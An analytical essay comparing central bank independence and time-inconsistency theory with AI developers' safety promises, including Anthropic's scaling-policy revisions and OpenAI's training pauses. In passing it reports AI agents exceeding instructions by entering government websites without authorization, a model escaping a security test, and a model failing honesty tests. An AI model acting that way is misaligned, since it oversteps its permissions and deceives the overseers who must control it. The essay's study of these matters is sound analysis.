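President Donald Trump wanted lower interest rates than the Federal Reserve would set. In August 2025 he tried to dismiss Fed governor Lisa Cook over allegations that she had committed mortgage fraud before taking office. Cook denies the allegations and says the case was about her refusal to give in to political pressure over interest rates (Sherman, *Supreme Court says Fed’s Cook can keep her job for now*, 2026). No president had removed a Federal Reserve official since the bank's creation in 1913 (Reuters, *Supreme Court rejects Trump’s bid to fire Fed governor Lisa Cook*, 2026). The Justice Department also opened a criminal investigation into Jerome Powell, then the chair, who regarded it as retaliation for not cutting rates.

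On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled in Cook's favour by five votes to four (Congressional Research Service, *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors*, 2026). Governors serve 14-year terms, and the president may remove them earlier only for "cause". The government argued that courts could not review the president's view of what counts as cause. The Court disagreed. It held that Cook was entitled to notice of the charges and a chance to answer them, and it let her stay in office while her case continues. It did not decide whether the allegations, if true, would justify removing her.

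The same day, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Court struck down similar protection for members of the Federal Trade Commission. It set out a general rule that presidents must be able to dismiss senior officials at will, and the Federal Reserve is so far the only exception.

The ruling protects the Federal Reserve mainly by making removal slower and more public. A president must now state the charges, consider a reply and defend the decision in court, so it is hard to replace a governor just before an interest rate vote. But the Court left the meaning of "cause" partly open, and Congress could repeal the protection with an ordinary law. A president can also influence policy without dismissing anyone, by choosing the next chair.

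Trump nominated Warsh to chair the Federal Reserve in January 2026, and Warsh replaced Powell on 22 May. According to ABC News' *Federal Reserve Chair Warsh emphasizes political independence, signals focus on inflation* (2026), Warsh had called for lower rates the year before, while effectively campaigning for the job. On 1 July he said that the Federal Reserve would remain independent and that anyone who thought it would accept inflation above 2% would be disappointed. He may have changed his position in response to new information, since the war with Iran had helped push consumer price inflation to 4.2% in May, or because he no longer needed Trump to give him the job.

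In September the Federal Reserve raised its interest rate by a quarter of a point, its first increase in three years, according to CBS News' *What the Fed's interest rate hike reveals about Warsh, Trump and inflation* (2026). *Trump Still Has Confidence in Kevin Warsh* (Bolt, 2026) reports that Trump said he had told Warsh to support the increase. It is therefore a weaker test of the Fed's independence than an increase Trump opposed would be.

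The committee left the rate at 3.75–4% in October, though Rainey reports that two of its 12 voting members, including Cook, wanted another increase. Later data showed that total and core PCE inflation had each risen by 0.2 percentage points between September and October. The consumer price index rose by 0.4% in October alone. Cameron (2026), in *Inflation report finds prices rose faster than expected before midterms*, explains that the index has no annual figure for that month because a government shutdown had interrupted data collection a year earlier. According to Xinhua, investors expect a quarter-point increase at the meeting on 8–9 December and another in January. Governor Christopher Waller has signalled that he could support a half-point increase.

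Warsh opposes forward guidance, the practice of telling the public what the central bank is likely to do next with interest rates. He did not submit his own forecast in June. A central bank that gives no guidance cannot break a promise about its next moves or be tied to an outdated plan, as the Federal Reserve was in 2021. But it also gives up the option of promising low rates in a deep recession, and the public has little besides the 2% target to check its actions against.

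### The democratic objection

Independence gives unelected officials power over people's jobs, mortgages and savings. A 2026 essay in UnHerd argues that the British arrangement of 1997 suited a calmer world. In the financial crisis and the pandemic, central banks had to make political choices about who would bear the costs. The essay predicts more such choices as AI displaces workers, and calls for a serious debate about how central banks and elected governments should work together.

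The essay does not defend the politicians who are attacking independence. It says that Trump and Nigel Farage, who has promised to put a supporter of Brexit in charge of the Bank of England, want to run the economy hot while in office and leave the consequences to their successors. It also says investors would punish a British government that took control of the Bank, just as they punished Liz Truss's government in 2022 for announcing tax cuts without saying how it would pay for them.

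Posen's research supports the objection more strongly than the theory of inflation bias does. In the running example everyone loses from discretion, so nobody has a reason to object when the government gives it up. If some people lose their jobs because of disinflation while lenders and savers benefit, independence also settles a conflict between these groups, and voters can reasonably ask for a say in it.

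Supporters of independence can reply that instrument independence, as Debelle and Fischer define it, leaves the choice of goal to elected politicians. The Cato Institute reports that an overwhelming majority of academics and central bankers still support independence. Wilkins, who sits on the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, agrees that central banks' newer tools can affect public finances and the distribution of wealth. She would require central banks to explain large bond purchases publicly, assess who gains and loses from them, plan how to end them, and have them reviewed externally afterward.

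This defence works best for interest rates. Parliament can set an inflation target, and anyone can see whether the bank has met it. A government that set rates itself would face the temptation Kydland and Prescott described, even if most voters wanted low inflation. The defence is weaker when a central bank decides which markets to rescue, because the goal is vaguer, success is harder to measure, and the theory of inflation bias gives no reason to keep elected politicians out of the decision.

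Elections restrain politicians to some extent. Cameron reports that American voters gave the Democrats control of both houses of Congress in November 2026, in large part because of inflation and the cost of living. Trump had backed higher interest rates less than two months earlier. But elections give politicians much less reason to refuse a boom if the inflation will arrive only after the vote.

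## Do AI developers face the same temptation?

Central banks are tempted to break their promises because people act on them and cannot quickly undo what they have done. A developer faces the same temptation only if someone relies on its safety promise before it decides whether to expand and cannot easily reverse course, and if that reliance lets the developer gain by breaking the promise.

### Who relies on a safety promise

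Some researchers turn down other jobs to join a company partly because of its safety policy. They can leave if the company breaks its promise, though it keeps the models they helped build. Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic in September 2026 rather than contribute to what he saw as a dangerous race with OpenAI, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* (Caputo, 2024) reports that almost half of OpenAI's safety researchers left in the year after the company replaced the board that had tried to remove its chief executive, Sam Altman. A developer has less to gain from breaking its promise if it expects staff to leave as a result, just as a government has less to gain from a capital tax if savers can withdraw their money in time.

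Customers rely on the developer's promise when they give a model access to their files or payment systems, because changing supplier can take months. But many would welcome a more capable model and might not mind if the developer released it early.

Legislators find it harder to reverse course. Caputo recounts that when California considered SB 1047, a bill on frontier AI, OpenAI and others argued for self-regulation, and the governor vetoed the bill in 2024 partly on such grounds. If a developer later breaks the promises that made self-regulation look adequate, a new law may take a year or more to pass.

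Rivals may also rely on the promise and slow their own work. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) shows why this tempts a developer to break it. Developers have internal models that outsiders have not seen, and the longer a model stays hidden, the bigger the lead a developer can build before its rival reacts.

### Inconclusive test results

In an invented example, a company announces that it will allow a riskier use of its model only if tests show that the use is safe, and that it will hold back if the results are inconclusive. If people trust it to hold back, skilled researchers join, customers sign up and legislators leave it alone. Together, these benefits are worth 6 to the company, in arbitrary units. The test results are then inconclusive. Allowing the riskier use anyway would bring a net gain of 2, and holding back would bring 0.

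A developer that has bound itself to hold gets a payoff of 6. One that everyone trusted, but that then expands, gets 8. If everyone foresees that it will expand, nobody trusts it, and it gets only 2. The outcomes rank in the same order as in the central bank example, where the loss was 8 after a surprise, 16 after a kept promise and 32 under foreseen discretion.

By the time the results arrive, the developer has already benefited from being trusted, so that benefit no longer affects its decision. In this respect the gate is more like a patent than surprise inflation, because expanding is worth 2 whether or not anyone trusted the developer, while inflation raises output only if people did not expect it.

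For a binding promise to benefit the developer, trust must also be worth more than the expansion. If trust were worth only 1, the developer would get 1 from a binding promise and 2 from discretion, so it would do better to promise nothing. A young company with few customers and no regulator watching it may be in that position.

### When a rival would take the market

Now suppose that if the developer holds, a rival will expand and take customers worth 7. A binding promise then brings 6 − 7 = −1, while foreseen discretion still brings 2. The developer would refuse to bind itself even before anyone had relied on its promise. Its preference is the same in advance as at the gate, so it has a collective action problem rather than a time-inconsistency problem.

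| | No rival | Holding costs 3 | Holding costs 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding promise | 6 | 3 | −1 |
| Surprise breach | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Foreseen discretion | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The middle column shows that a weaker rival makes time inconsistency worse. The developer would still choose to bind itself, but once people trust it, it gains 5 instead of 2 by breaking its promise. It stops wanting to bind itself only when holding lowers its payoff by more than 4.

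If the rival faces the same choice, and each gains the 7 that the other loses, the situation is a prisoner's dilemma. Both get 6 if both bind themselves and 2 if neither does. If only one binds itself, it gets −1 and the other gets 2 + 7 = 9. Each does better by staying free whatever the other does, but both would accept a rule that bound them both.

A useful test is whether the developer would have signed a binding promise before anyone relied on it. If it would have, but now wants to expand deployment without having learned anything new, time inconsistency is a likely explanation. If it would have signed only if its rivals did too, it has a collective action problem. If it would have refused even then, it never wanted the gate. When no binding promise is on offer, saying it would sign one doesn't commit the developer to anything, so what it actually signs is better evidence.

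Developers' public statements mostly point to a collective action problem. Fortune (2026) reports that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the American government to help build tools to slow AI development if this became necessary. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a growing consensus that no company can risk slowing down alone. According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic's Jack Clark complained of having a gas pedal but no brake, yet the company did not call for an immediate pause by one developer. Berkowitz's *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026) recounts how the four biggest developers then all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on a Saturday in September.

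These statements are weak evidence, because a company that would have expanded anyway can still blame its rivals. Companies may also want common rules for commercial reasons. Critics cited by Fudenberg and Koh warn that government intervention could mainly protect established firms and their profits.

### Would a rival slow down too?

The figure of −1 assumes that the rival expands whatever the developer does. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model companies that divide their resources between speed and safety while racing to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental tasks. According to UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, if one company can convincingly commit to moving more cautiously, its competitors should slow down as well. In the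 gate example, a binding promise would become worthwhile again if the rival slowed enough to cut the loss caused by holding from 7 to 3.

It is uncertain how much rivals would slow if one company did. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three companies racing from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, the race takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule that maximized the companies' joint payoff would lengthen it to 69 months and cut the chance to 4.1%. If only one company adopts the slower pace, the others slow only part of the way, and much of the benefit is lost. The scenario relies partly on the judgements of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the comparison between one company slowing and all three slowing is more informative than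 the percentages.

Six AI and chip companies made a joint promise in September 2026, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It commits them to safety controls and audits, but Gan notes that it has no penalties and sets no limit on speed. In the model, each company therefore gains as much from going faster as it did before the accord.

Even the risk of a catastrophe that would ruin everyone may not remove the temptation. Suppose that if either or both developers expand, each faces an expected loss of 5 from such a disaster. If its rival has bound itself, a developer gets 6 by doing the same and 9 − 5 = 4 by staying free, so it binds itself. If its rival has not, the developer gets −1 − 5 = −6 by binding itself and 2 − 5 = −3 by staying free, so it stays free. Mutual restraint and a race can therefore both be stable, and the outcome depends on what each developer expects of the other.

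When the rival will expand anyway, the cost of 5 applies whether or not the developer expands too, so it doesn't affect the choice. For a similar reason, *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes that the fear of coming second outweighs a danger that all the racers share. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that companies in a crowded market may race even when each expects success to leave it worse off. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) rejects the view that racing is always the better choice, partly because racing makes opponents more likely to race.

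Fudenberg and Koh's model reconciles some of these results. Two firms choose how fast to advance while safety research progresses at a fixed rate, and the danger depends on how far the more capable firm's technology is ahead of safety. If the danger is low, both firms race. If it is intermediate, either racing or restraint can last. If the danger is high enough, permanent racing is not an equilibrium, because a firm that pauses can expect its rival to hold back too, for fear of disaster. Developers who disagree about the size of the danger may therefore also disagree about whether a rival would follow their example.

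Promises between rivals can help if someone punishes those who break them. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models developers racing for a large prize. Each developer either takes precautions at every step or skips them all. Skipping them is faster but risks a disaster that wipes out the developer's own gains. If it makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, private and collective interests conflict when the risk of disaster is between about 33% and 78%. Below that range, developers do better as a group by taking the risk, and above it, they tend to take precautions without any intervention.

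Han and colleagues then let pairs of developers promise each other to be careful. A developer that breaks its promise is slowed down as punishment, but one that makes no promise may take risks without being punished. This reduces unsafe development where interests conflict, while leaving developers free to take risks that benefit the group. But if punishing a developer slows the punisher just as much, some developers still make promises and break them.

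When the risk of disaster is moderate, the most successful developers in this model take precautions only with partners who make the same promise, the kind of agreement a developer facing −1 would want. When the risk is high, the most successful developers make no promise and always take precautions. The model is less informative about time inconsistency, because developers choose one strategy for the whole race and never reconsider at a gate. Developers who break their promise planned to do so from the start, so they act in bad faith.

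### New evidence and slipping standards

Developers learn a great deal between making a promise and having to keep it. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, in March 2024 Claude Opus 3 could complete software tasks that take a person about four minutes. Two years later, Claude Opus 4.6 could complete tasks that take a person 12 hours, 180 times as long. A deployment gate designed for the first model may be a poor fit for the second.

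The tests are also imperfect. Holden Karnofsky's primer for the Carnegie Endowment describes an ideal test of whether a model could help a novice make a biological weapon. Researchers would give the model to people with no expertise and compare their progress with that of a control group. This would be dangerous and slow, so when he wrote, developers mostly used simpler tests, such as questions about biology. A poor score on an easy test is reassuring, but a good score does not prove that the model is dangerous.

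Suppose that a model scores well on the questions and so fails the gate, but a later laboratory trial with harmless materials shows that novices do no better with its help. A developer that then releases the model is acting on new information, and it would gladly have written this exception into its original policy. If it feared losing 7 to a rival, it would also have written an exception for cases where a rival had released a similar model. It would not have written one for releases that would earn a lot of money, because nobody would trust a gate with that exception.

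When test results are inconclusive, it is harder to tell whether a developer is responding to evidence or giving in to temptation, because it can keep testing until it gets the answer it wants. If a dangerous model has a 20% chance of passing a test by luck, it has a 67% chance of passing at least one of five independent tests. Each new result is real evidence, but the decision to stop testing after the first pass may come from temptation.

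Standards can also slip without anyone breaking a promise. Suppose a developer gives a model more autonomy whenever its rate of serious errors is at most 10% higher than in the last use it approved. Ten such decisions can raise the rate to 2.6 times its original level. The developer might have refused an increase of that size if someone had proposed it all at once.

The company might also have signed a binding limit beforehand, so the signing test alone cannot distinguish this drift from time inconsistency. But drift can happen even when a company keeps its policy secret and no outsider relies on it. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) uses a game in which risk builds up similarly. Two companies choose between safe and unsafe development in each of about nine rounds. The unsafe choice always has the higher payoff in the current round, but each use raises the chance of losing everything at the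 end. Measuring each expansion against the original standard would reveal drift but would do nothing about a rival.

### Where the analogy is weak

The Bank of England's promise concerns a number that statisticians publish every month, but AI developers have no agreed equivalent. The AI Futures Project has suggested capping each company's risk of causing an existential catastrophe at, for example, 1% a month, with outside assessors judging the risk. But Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, points out that nobody has measured how much a given amount of safety research reduces the danger. In the paper's scenario, a developer can keep to a similar cap and delay no milestone by more than 12 months only if safety research is at least 57% as productive as assumed. A developer could sincerely promise to keep to both limits and later discover that it had to break one.

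Outsiders cannot easily infer a breach from results either. Suppose that ignoring a gate raises the yearly chance of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe falls only from 99% to 90%, so outsiders would learn little from a decade without one about whether the developer had kept its word. They could learn much more about whether a central bank had kept its word from ten years of inflation data.

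Reputation may also be a weaker restraint, because a developer faces few decisions of comparable importance. In the gate example without a rival, a breach gains 2 now. If people then distrust the developer at the next gate, it gets 2 there instead of 6. It will keep its promise if the next gate counts at least half as much as this one, the same condition as for the central bank. But there may be no comparable next gate. And if this expansion is worth 5 while later ones are worth 2, the gain from a breach exceeds the later loss of 4, however patient the developer is.

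After the 1970s, central banks could bring inflation down again, though doing so caused a recession. A developer can withdraw a service, but it cannot recover a model that thieves have copied. The Carnegie Endowment primer notes that anyone who has the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, may be able to undo its training to refuse harmful requests. Irreversible harm strengthens the case for deciding in advance. It also makes the threat of losing trust a weaker safeguard, because trust is lost only after the harm is done.

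Much of the harm would fall on people who have no dealings with the developer. In Barro and Gordon's theory, the central bank shares the public's aims and everyone loses from discretion. The gate example includes only the developer's gains and losses. Suppose that expanding after inconclusive results also imposes an expected harm of 10 on outsiders. If trust is worth only 1 to the developer, it would still choose to expand, both in advance and at the gate. Its choices would be consistent, so a device that helped it carry out its plan would not protect outsiders.

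### When the comparison is useful

The analogy is most useful for explaining how a sincere developer can break its promise, and why it might benefit from giving up the power to do so. Caputo draws a related lesson from the Federal Reserve, arguing that safety teams need protection from a chief executive under commercial pressure, much as central bankers need protection from a president who wants a boom before an election. That argument depends more on a conflict between profit and the public interest than on time inconsistency, because it would apply even if nobody had relied on the company's promises.

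The analogy's main danger is that it may suggest the wrong remedy. A developer that binds itself when holding costs 7 loses its market, and the public gains little if the rival expands anyway. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that companies cannot credibly promise to maintain safety standards without outside enforcement. This is too sweeping if staff or customers can punish a broken promise severely enough, but it is plausible where rivals are close. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) raises the risk that the power to make binding promises can also do harm. For instance, a developer could commit itself to matching every expansion by a rival.

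The comparison with central banks fits a developer with a comfortable lead better than one in a close race. A developer that is six months ahead and gets inconclusive test results can spend two more months testing and still be first. Because the delay would do it little harm, competition is a weak reason for it to expand deployment at once.

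## What developers promised and what they did when the time came

In September 2023 Anthropic became the first company to publish a safety framework for frontier AI, the Responsible Scaling Policy. It has since rewritten the policy several times. Readers can compare what the company promised while dangerous models were hypothetical with what it promised once it expected to build them soon.

### A pause with a footnote

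Anthropic matched each level of capability with a set of safeguards, which it called an AI Safety Level, or ASL. ASL-3 included filters to block requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. The company left ASL-4 and above largely undefined because it did not yet know what models at those levels would require.

Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if the safeguards were not ready in time. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an article on the blog of the research centre GovAI, Williams and Freund quote the company describing its policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate protection.

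The promise always had an exception. A footnote in the first version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help prevent. The second version, published in October 2024, allowed this if a rival had passed or would soon pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then also urge the US government to regulate.

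This change made the promise much weaker. Unlike the wars that let governments suspend the gold standard, the new trigger was neither rare nor obvious to everyone. American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart, as Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in an essay (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Some rival is therefore close to the next threshold nearly all the time. Anthropic would also have judged for itself whether that rival's safeguards were equivalent, without being able to inspect the rival's unreleased models.

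| Version | If safeguards are not ready | Role of rivals |
|---|---|---|
| First, 2023 | Pause | Exception for an extreme emergency |
| Second, 2024 | Pause | Exception if a rival is about to pass the threshold without equivalent safeguards |
| 3.0, February 2026 | No promise to pause | Stronger safeguards if rivals adopt them or Anthropic has a clear lead |

Anthropic kept the main commitment that came due under the first two versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy. In May 2025 it could not tell whether its newest model had crossed the policy's threshold for biological weapons, and it put the ASL-3 safeguards in place anyway. It later called the cost reasonable, so this was a fairly mild test of the commitment.

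### Version 3.0

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which contains no promise to pause. It divides safeguards into two lists. The first covers what the company will do regardless of its rivals, mainly keeping its ASL-3 protections for models that could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. The second contains "industry-wide recommendations", including security strong enough to stop a foreign state from stealing a model's weights. Anthropic had presented some of these as its own commitments in earlier versions.

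Anthropic (2026) attributed the change partly to tests that showed less clearly than it had expected whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue convincingly that the risk is low. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out whether the risk is high, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such a trial ends.

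The company had also hoped that governments would help organize stricter safeguards by the time models needed them, but governments had not done so. Some of those safeguards may be more than any single company can provide. RAND, a research organization, says that security against the most capable states is "currently not possible" and will probably require help from national security agencies.

Competition was another reason. In the policy, Anthropic argues that if it paused while others went ahead, less responsible developers could take the lead and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research.

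Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, also defended it with an argument about incentives. Under the old policy, crossing a threshold could force Anthropic to adopt very costly safeguards or stop work, which gave it a reason not to declare that it had crossed one. A central bank has a similar reason to misreport if only it can see whether there is a slump. When a developer judges its own results, a strict rule with severe consequences may lead it to read the evidence generously. This is a good argument against combining high stakes with self-assessment, but Anthropic could also have solved the problem by letting someone else judge the results.

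Critics replied that a promise is not a commitment if whoever made it can rewrite it. Many people had thought the promise to pause was binding, and Williams and Freund fault Anthropic for not correcting them. The critics are right in the economists' sense of "commitment", because Anthropic could withdraw the promise by publishing a new document, and the main consequence was some damage to its reputation.

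Williams and Freund disliked version 3.0 at first but came to view it more favourably. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. As they see it, the company could have paused and fallen behind, or kept the promise and used the escape clause, which would have tempted it to argue that its models added little to the danger. They prefer what it did instead, which was to drop the promise openly and publish more about the risks. But they think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and they worry that other companies will copy the retreat without the added transparency. Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress.

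To lower its safeguards under the second version, Anthropic had to invoke an exception and make its case to the government. Under the new version, it can leave the stronger safeguards on the list of recommendations without doing either. If rivals never adopt them, Anthropic may end up with the same safeguards under either version, but now it doesn't have to announce a decision that others could criticize.

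### Why the promise did not last

What Anthropic learned explains some of the changes. A company that finds it cannot protect a model from the most capable states has good reason to stop promising that it will. But this does not explain why Anthropic dropped the pause, which it had designed for when safeguards were not ready. If safeguards are harder to build than expected, a pause is more likely to be needed, and the difficulty is a reason to abandon it only if rivals will not wait.

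Competition is therefore the better explanation, and the history of the footnote supports it. By October 2024, well before it dropped the pause, Anthropic was unwilling to make a promise that would bind it even if rivals went ahead. Amodei now supports a law that would let the government block dangerous training at every company, as one would expect if Anthropic were willing to be bound as long as its rivals were too. But Williams and Freund noted in early 2026 that Anthropic had done less to obtain such rules than its own argument required.

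Time inconsistency may also have played a part, since people had relied on the promise. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that many of Anthropic's recruits joined because it was known for some responsible practice. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union built on frameworks like Anthropic's in their rules for frontier AI. By February 2026, the company had already received much of the benefit of being trusted.

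Anthropic says that it changed the policy before reaching the higher levels, which is better than breaking the promise after reaching them. But a researcher who turned down another job in 2023 because of the promised pause could not adjust in time, as a union can when it hears of a new inflation target before its next pay deal.

The policy has also drifted somewhat. Until version 3.0, the first threshold for AI research was a model that could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, and crossing it required the company to explain how it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. Version 3.0 drops that requirement and has only a higher threshold, at which AI compresses two years of progress into one. Anthropic had reasons for each change, but someone who had read only the 2023 version would find much less protection in the 2026 one. Drift explains the widened footnote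 better than it explains the removal of the pause commitment, which Anthropic announced and defended in public.

The texts cannot show how much of the change was due to temptation and how much to rivals, because Anthropic has never had to decide whether to pause when it had no close rivals.

### What other developers reserved the right to do

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a similar exception. In the April 2025 version, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It set four conditions: it would first confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. The public acknowledgement is the most useful condition because outsiders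 can check it, while OpenAI itself decides whether it has met the other three.

Google DeepMind went further in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. It described some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and warned that its own adoption of the framework might depend on whether others adopted something similar. Anthropic made a similar split between commitments and recommendations a year later. The three companies started from different positions and reached much the same one, which is further evidence that competition limits what any of them will promise alone.

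Each of these conditions can be reasonable by itself, but if every company will lower its safeguards when a rival does, one careless developer can release all the others from their promises. That developer need not be the most capable, since a rival that was only approaching a threshold would have been enough under the second version of Anthropic's policy.

In December 2025 Lily Stelling, Malcolm Murray and colleagues published scores for 12 companies' safety frameworks, based on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and a framework that combined the best existing practices would have scored only 52%. Most companies had not specified the capabilities at which they would pause development, which leaves the decision to their leaders when the time comes. At OpenAI, for example, an internal safety group makes recommendations, but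 the leadership decides, overseen by a board committee. The study graded documents rather than conduct, so a low score does not prove that a company behaves carelessly.

### OpenAI's pauses

In July 2026 a security test of OpenAI's models turned into a real attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 18 August OpenAI announced a slowdown. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites this incident and early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the hacking ability that OpenAI's framework classes as "Critical". At that level, the framework requires safeguards during development as well as before release.

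OpenAI paused only reinforcement learning on its newest models, for two weeks, according to Liu (2026) in *“Slamming on the Brakes”, OpenAI Suspends Frontier Model Training for Two Weeks*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. In this later stage of training, a model improves by attempting tasks and receiving scores. By the time of the announcement, OpenAI had resumed some of this work, but its largest planned run was still on hold. It had also introduced monitoring meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of suspicious activity. The monitoring used roughly a fifth as much computing power as the activity it watched.

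New information explains this episode well, because OpenAI had learned that its models could escape a test, while its framework had addressed the other danger in advance. But OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the pause would affect more distant releases and new models would still arrive soon. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra 16 days after the announcement and described it as better than Anthropic's most advanced models (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*). Competition may therefore have influenced which work OpenAI was willing to hold back. Its second-quarter revenue had been $6.7 billion, while Anthropic's was more than $11.5 billion, and some investors were disappointed.

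At a staff meeting in September, Altman discussed a voluntary pause by OpenAI and rival developers. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, points out that OpenAI was also short of computing power and had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. A company without enough chips for its existing customers gives up less by postponing a large training run.

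Later that month OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that AI agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by entering government websites without authorization. On 28 September it also held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorized behaviour. The model had also failed tests of honesty, according to Stanciuc (2026, *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*).

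This is the clearest case of a developer stopping at a gate. OpenAI had planned the release for October and announced the delay the day before its annual developer conference, when a new model would have been most welcome. On 17 November it released GPT-6.2 Astra instead. Rojas (2026) lists GPT-6 Astra as the predecessor in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, which suggests that OpenAI never released the model that failed.

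Even so, outsiders cannot tell how firm OpenAI's standard was. They would need to know what standard it had set before running the tests, and whether it would have waited seven months instead of seven weeks. OpenAI also announced the delay the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, when appearing cautious was more useful than usual. According to Liu, some people online had already suggested in August that laboratories might use safety to explain training runs that had gone badly. Outsiders would find it hard to distinguish such an excuse from a real safety delay.

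### A threshold met by expectation

Anthropic's threshold for AI research can be met in two ways. One is a model that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is a doubling of the pace of progress, whether it has happened or Anthropic only expects it, with AI plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the increase.

It has been difficult to judge whether AI progress has doubled in speed. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) recounts that METR, a nonprofit evaluator, saw the unredacted report and calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures. METR thought Anthropic might already have crossed the threshold by 15 July, though most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned towards thinking it had not. No test of AI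 progress is precise enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2, so a developer whose promise depended on this number could easily believe the answer it preferred.

On 10 November, Anthropic declared in an amendment to its stock market listing filing that the threshold had been met. It based this on future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". In a document dated a day earlier, it had judged, with uncertainty, that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the earlier one was only about that model, while the declaration was about the direction of the company's research.

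Until February, Anthropic's policy treated an acceleration of this size as the higher of two research thresholds and required the company to pause if the required safeguards were not ready. Anthropic reached that threshold less than nine months after dropping the promise to pause. Under the current policy, it must instead pursue goals such as recording its critical development work, using AI to look for threats from people and AI systems inside the company, and testing its models' alignment systematically.

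Karnofsky's argument predicts this early declaration. Anthropic declared the threshold crossed before its current models had shown the effect, once crossing it no longer threatened to stop the company's work. Other explanations are that the evidence had grown since August and that a company risks being sued if it misleads investors in such a filing. Zinner found no separate announcement on Anthropic's website, which suggests that the filing mattered. The public cannot assess the forecasts behind the decision, because Anthropic withheld some of them to avoid helping its competitors.

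### Anthropic's delays

On 30 November Amodei described three separate delays. Anthropic had postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from large amounts of text and other data. The company had also paused the general release of some new frontier models until it could improve the filters that detect misuse, and had limited its own staff's use of one model while it strengthened monitoring. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) conflates these delays and applies the six weeks to a release, but the six weeks refer only to pretraining.

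*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the paragraph on pretraining, in which Amodei attributed the delay to a recent decision to require better security and alignment for the next generation. He said that no incident had caused it, and he did not mention the threshold that Anthropic had declared met that month. The company therefore waited because it fell short of a new standard it had set, not to keep an earlier promise, and its policy left it free to continue.

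This is evidence for McCallum's view that an institution with discretion can simply choose restraint, and against a purely competitive account of Anthropic's behaviour. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a month earlier, Mowshowitz (2026) had concluded from the filing that the company would not slow down by itself.

People disagree about how much the delay set Anthropic back. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race this close. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that it will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Both can be right about different things, because Anthropic's researchers can keep improving their methods and existing models while pretraining is on hold. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company might just have reached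 a point where it would have moved on to later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose such a pretence.

*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. Investors apparently did not expect the delay to lose the company much business, although one morning's trading may reflect other news. Better evidence that Anthropic gave something up is that it was moving more than 100 employees, including senior leaders, from the teams that build its models to safety and security, after moving dozens earlier.

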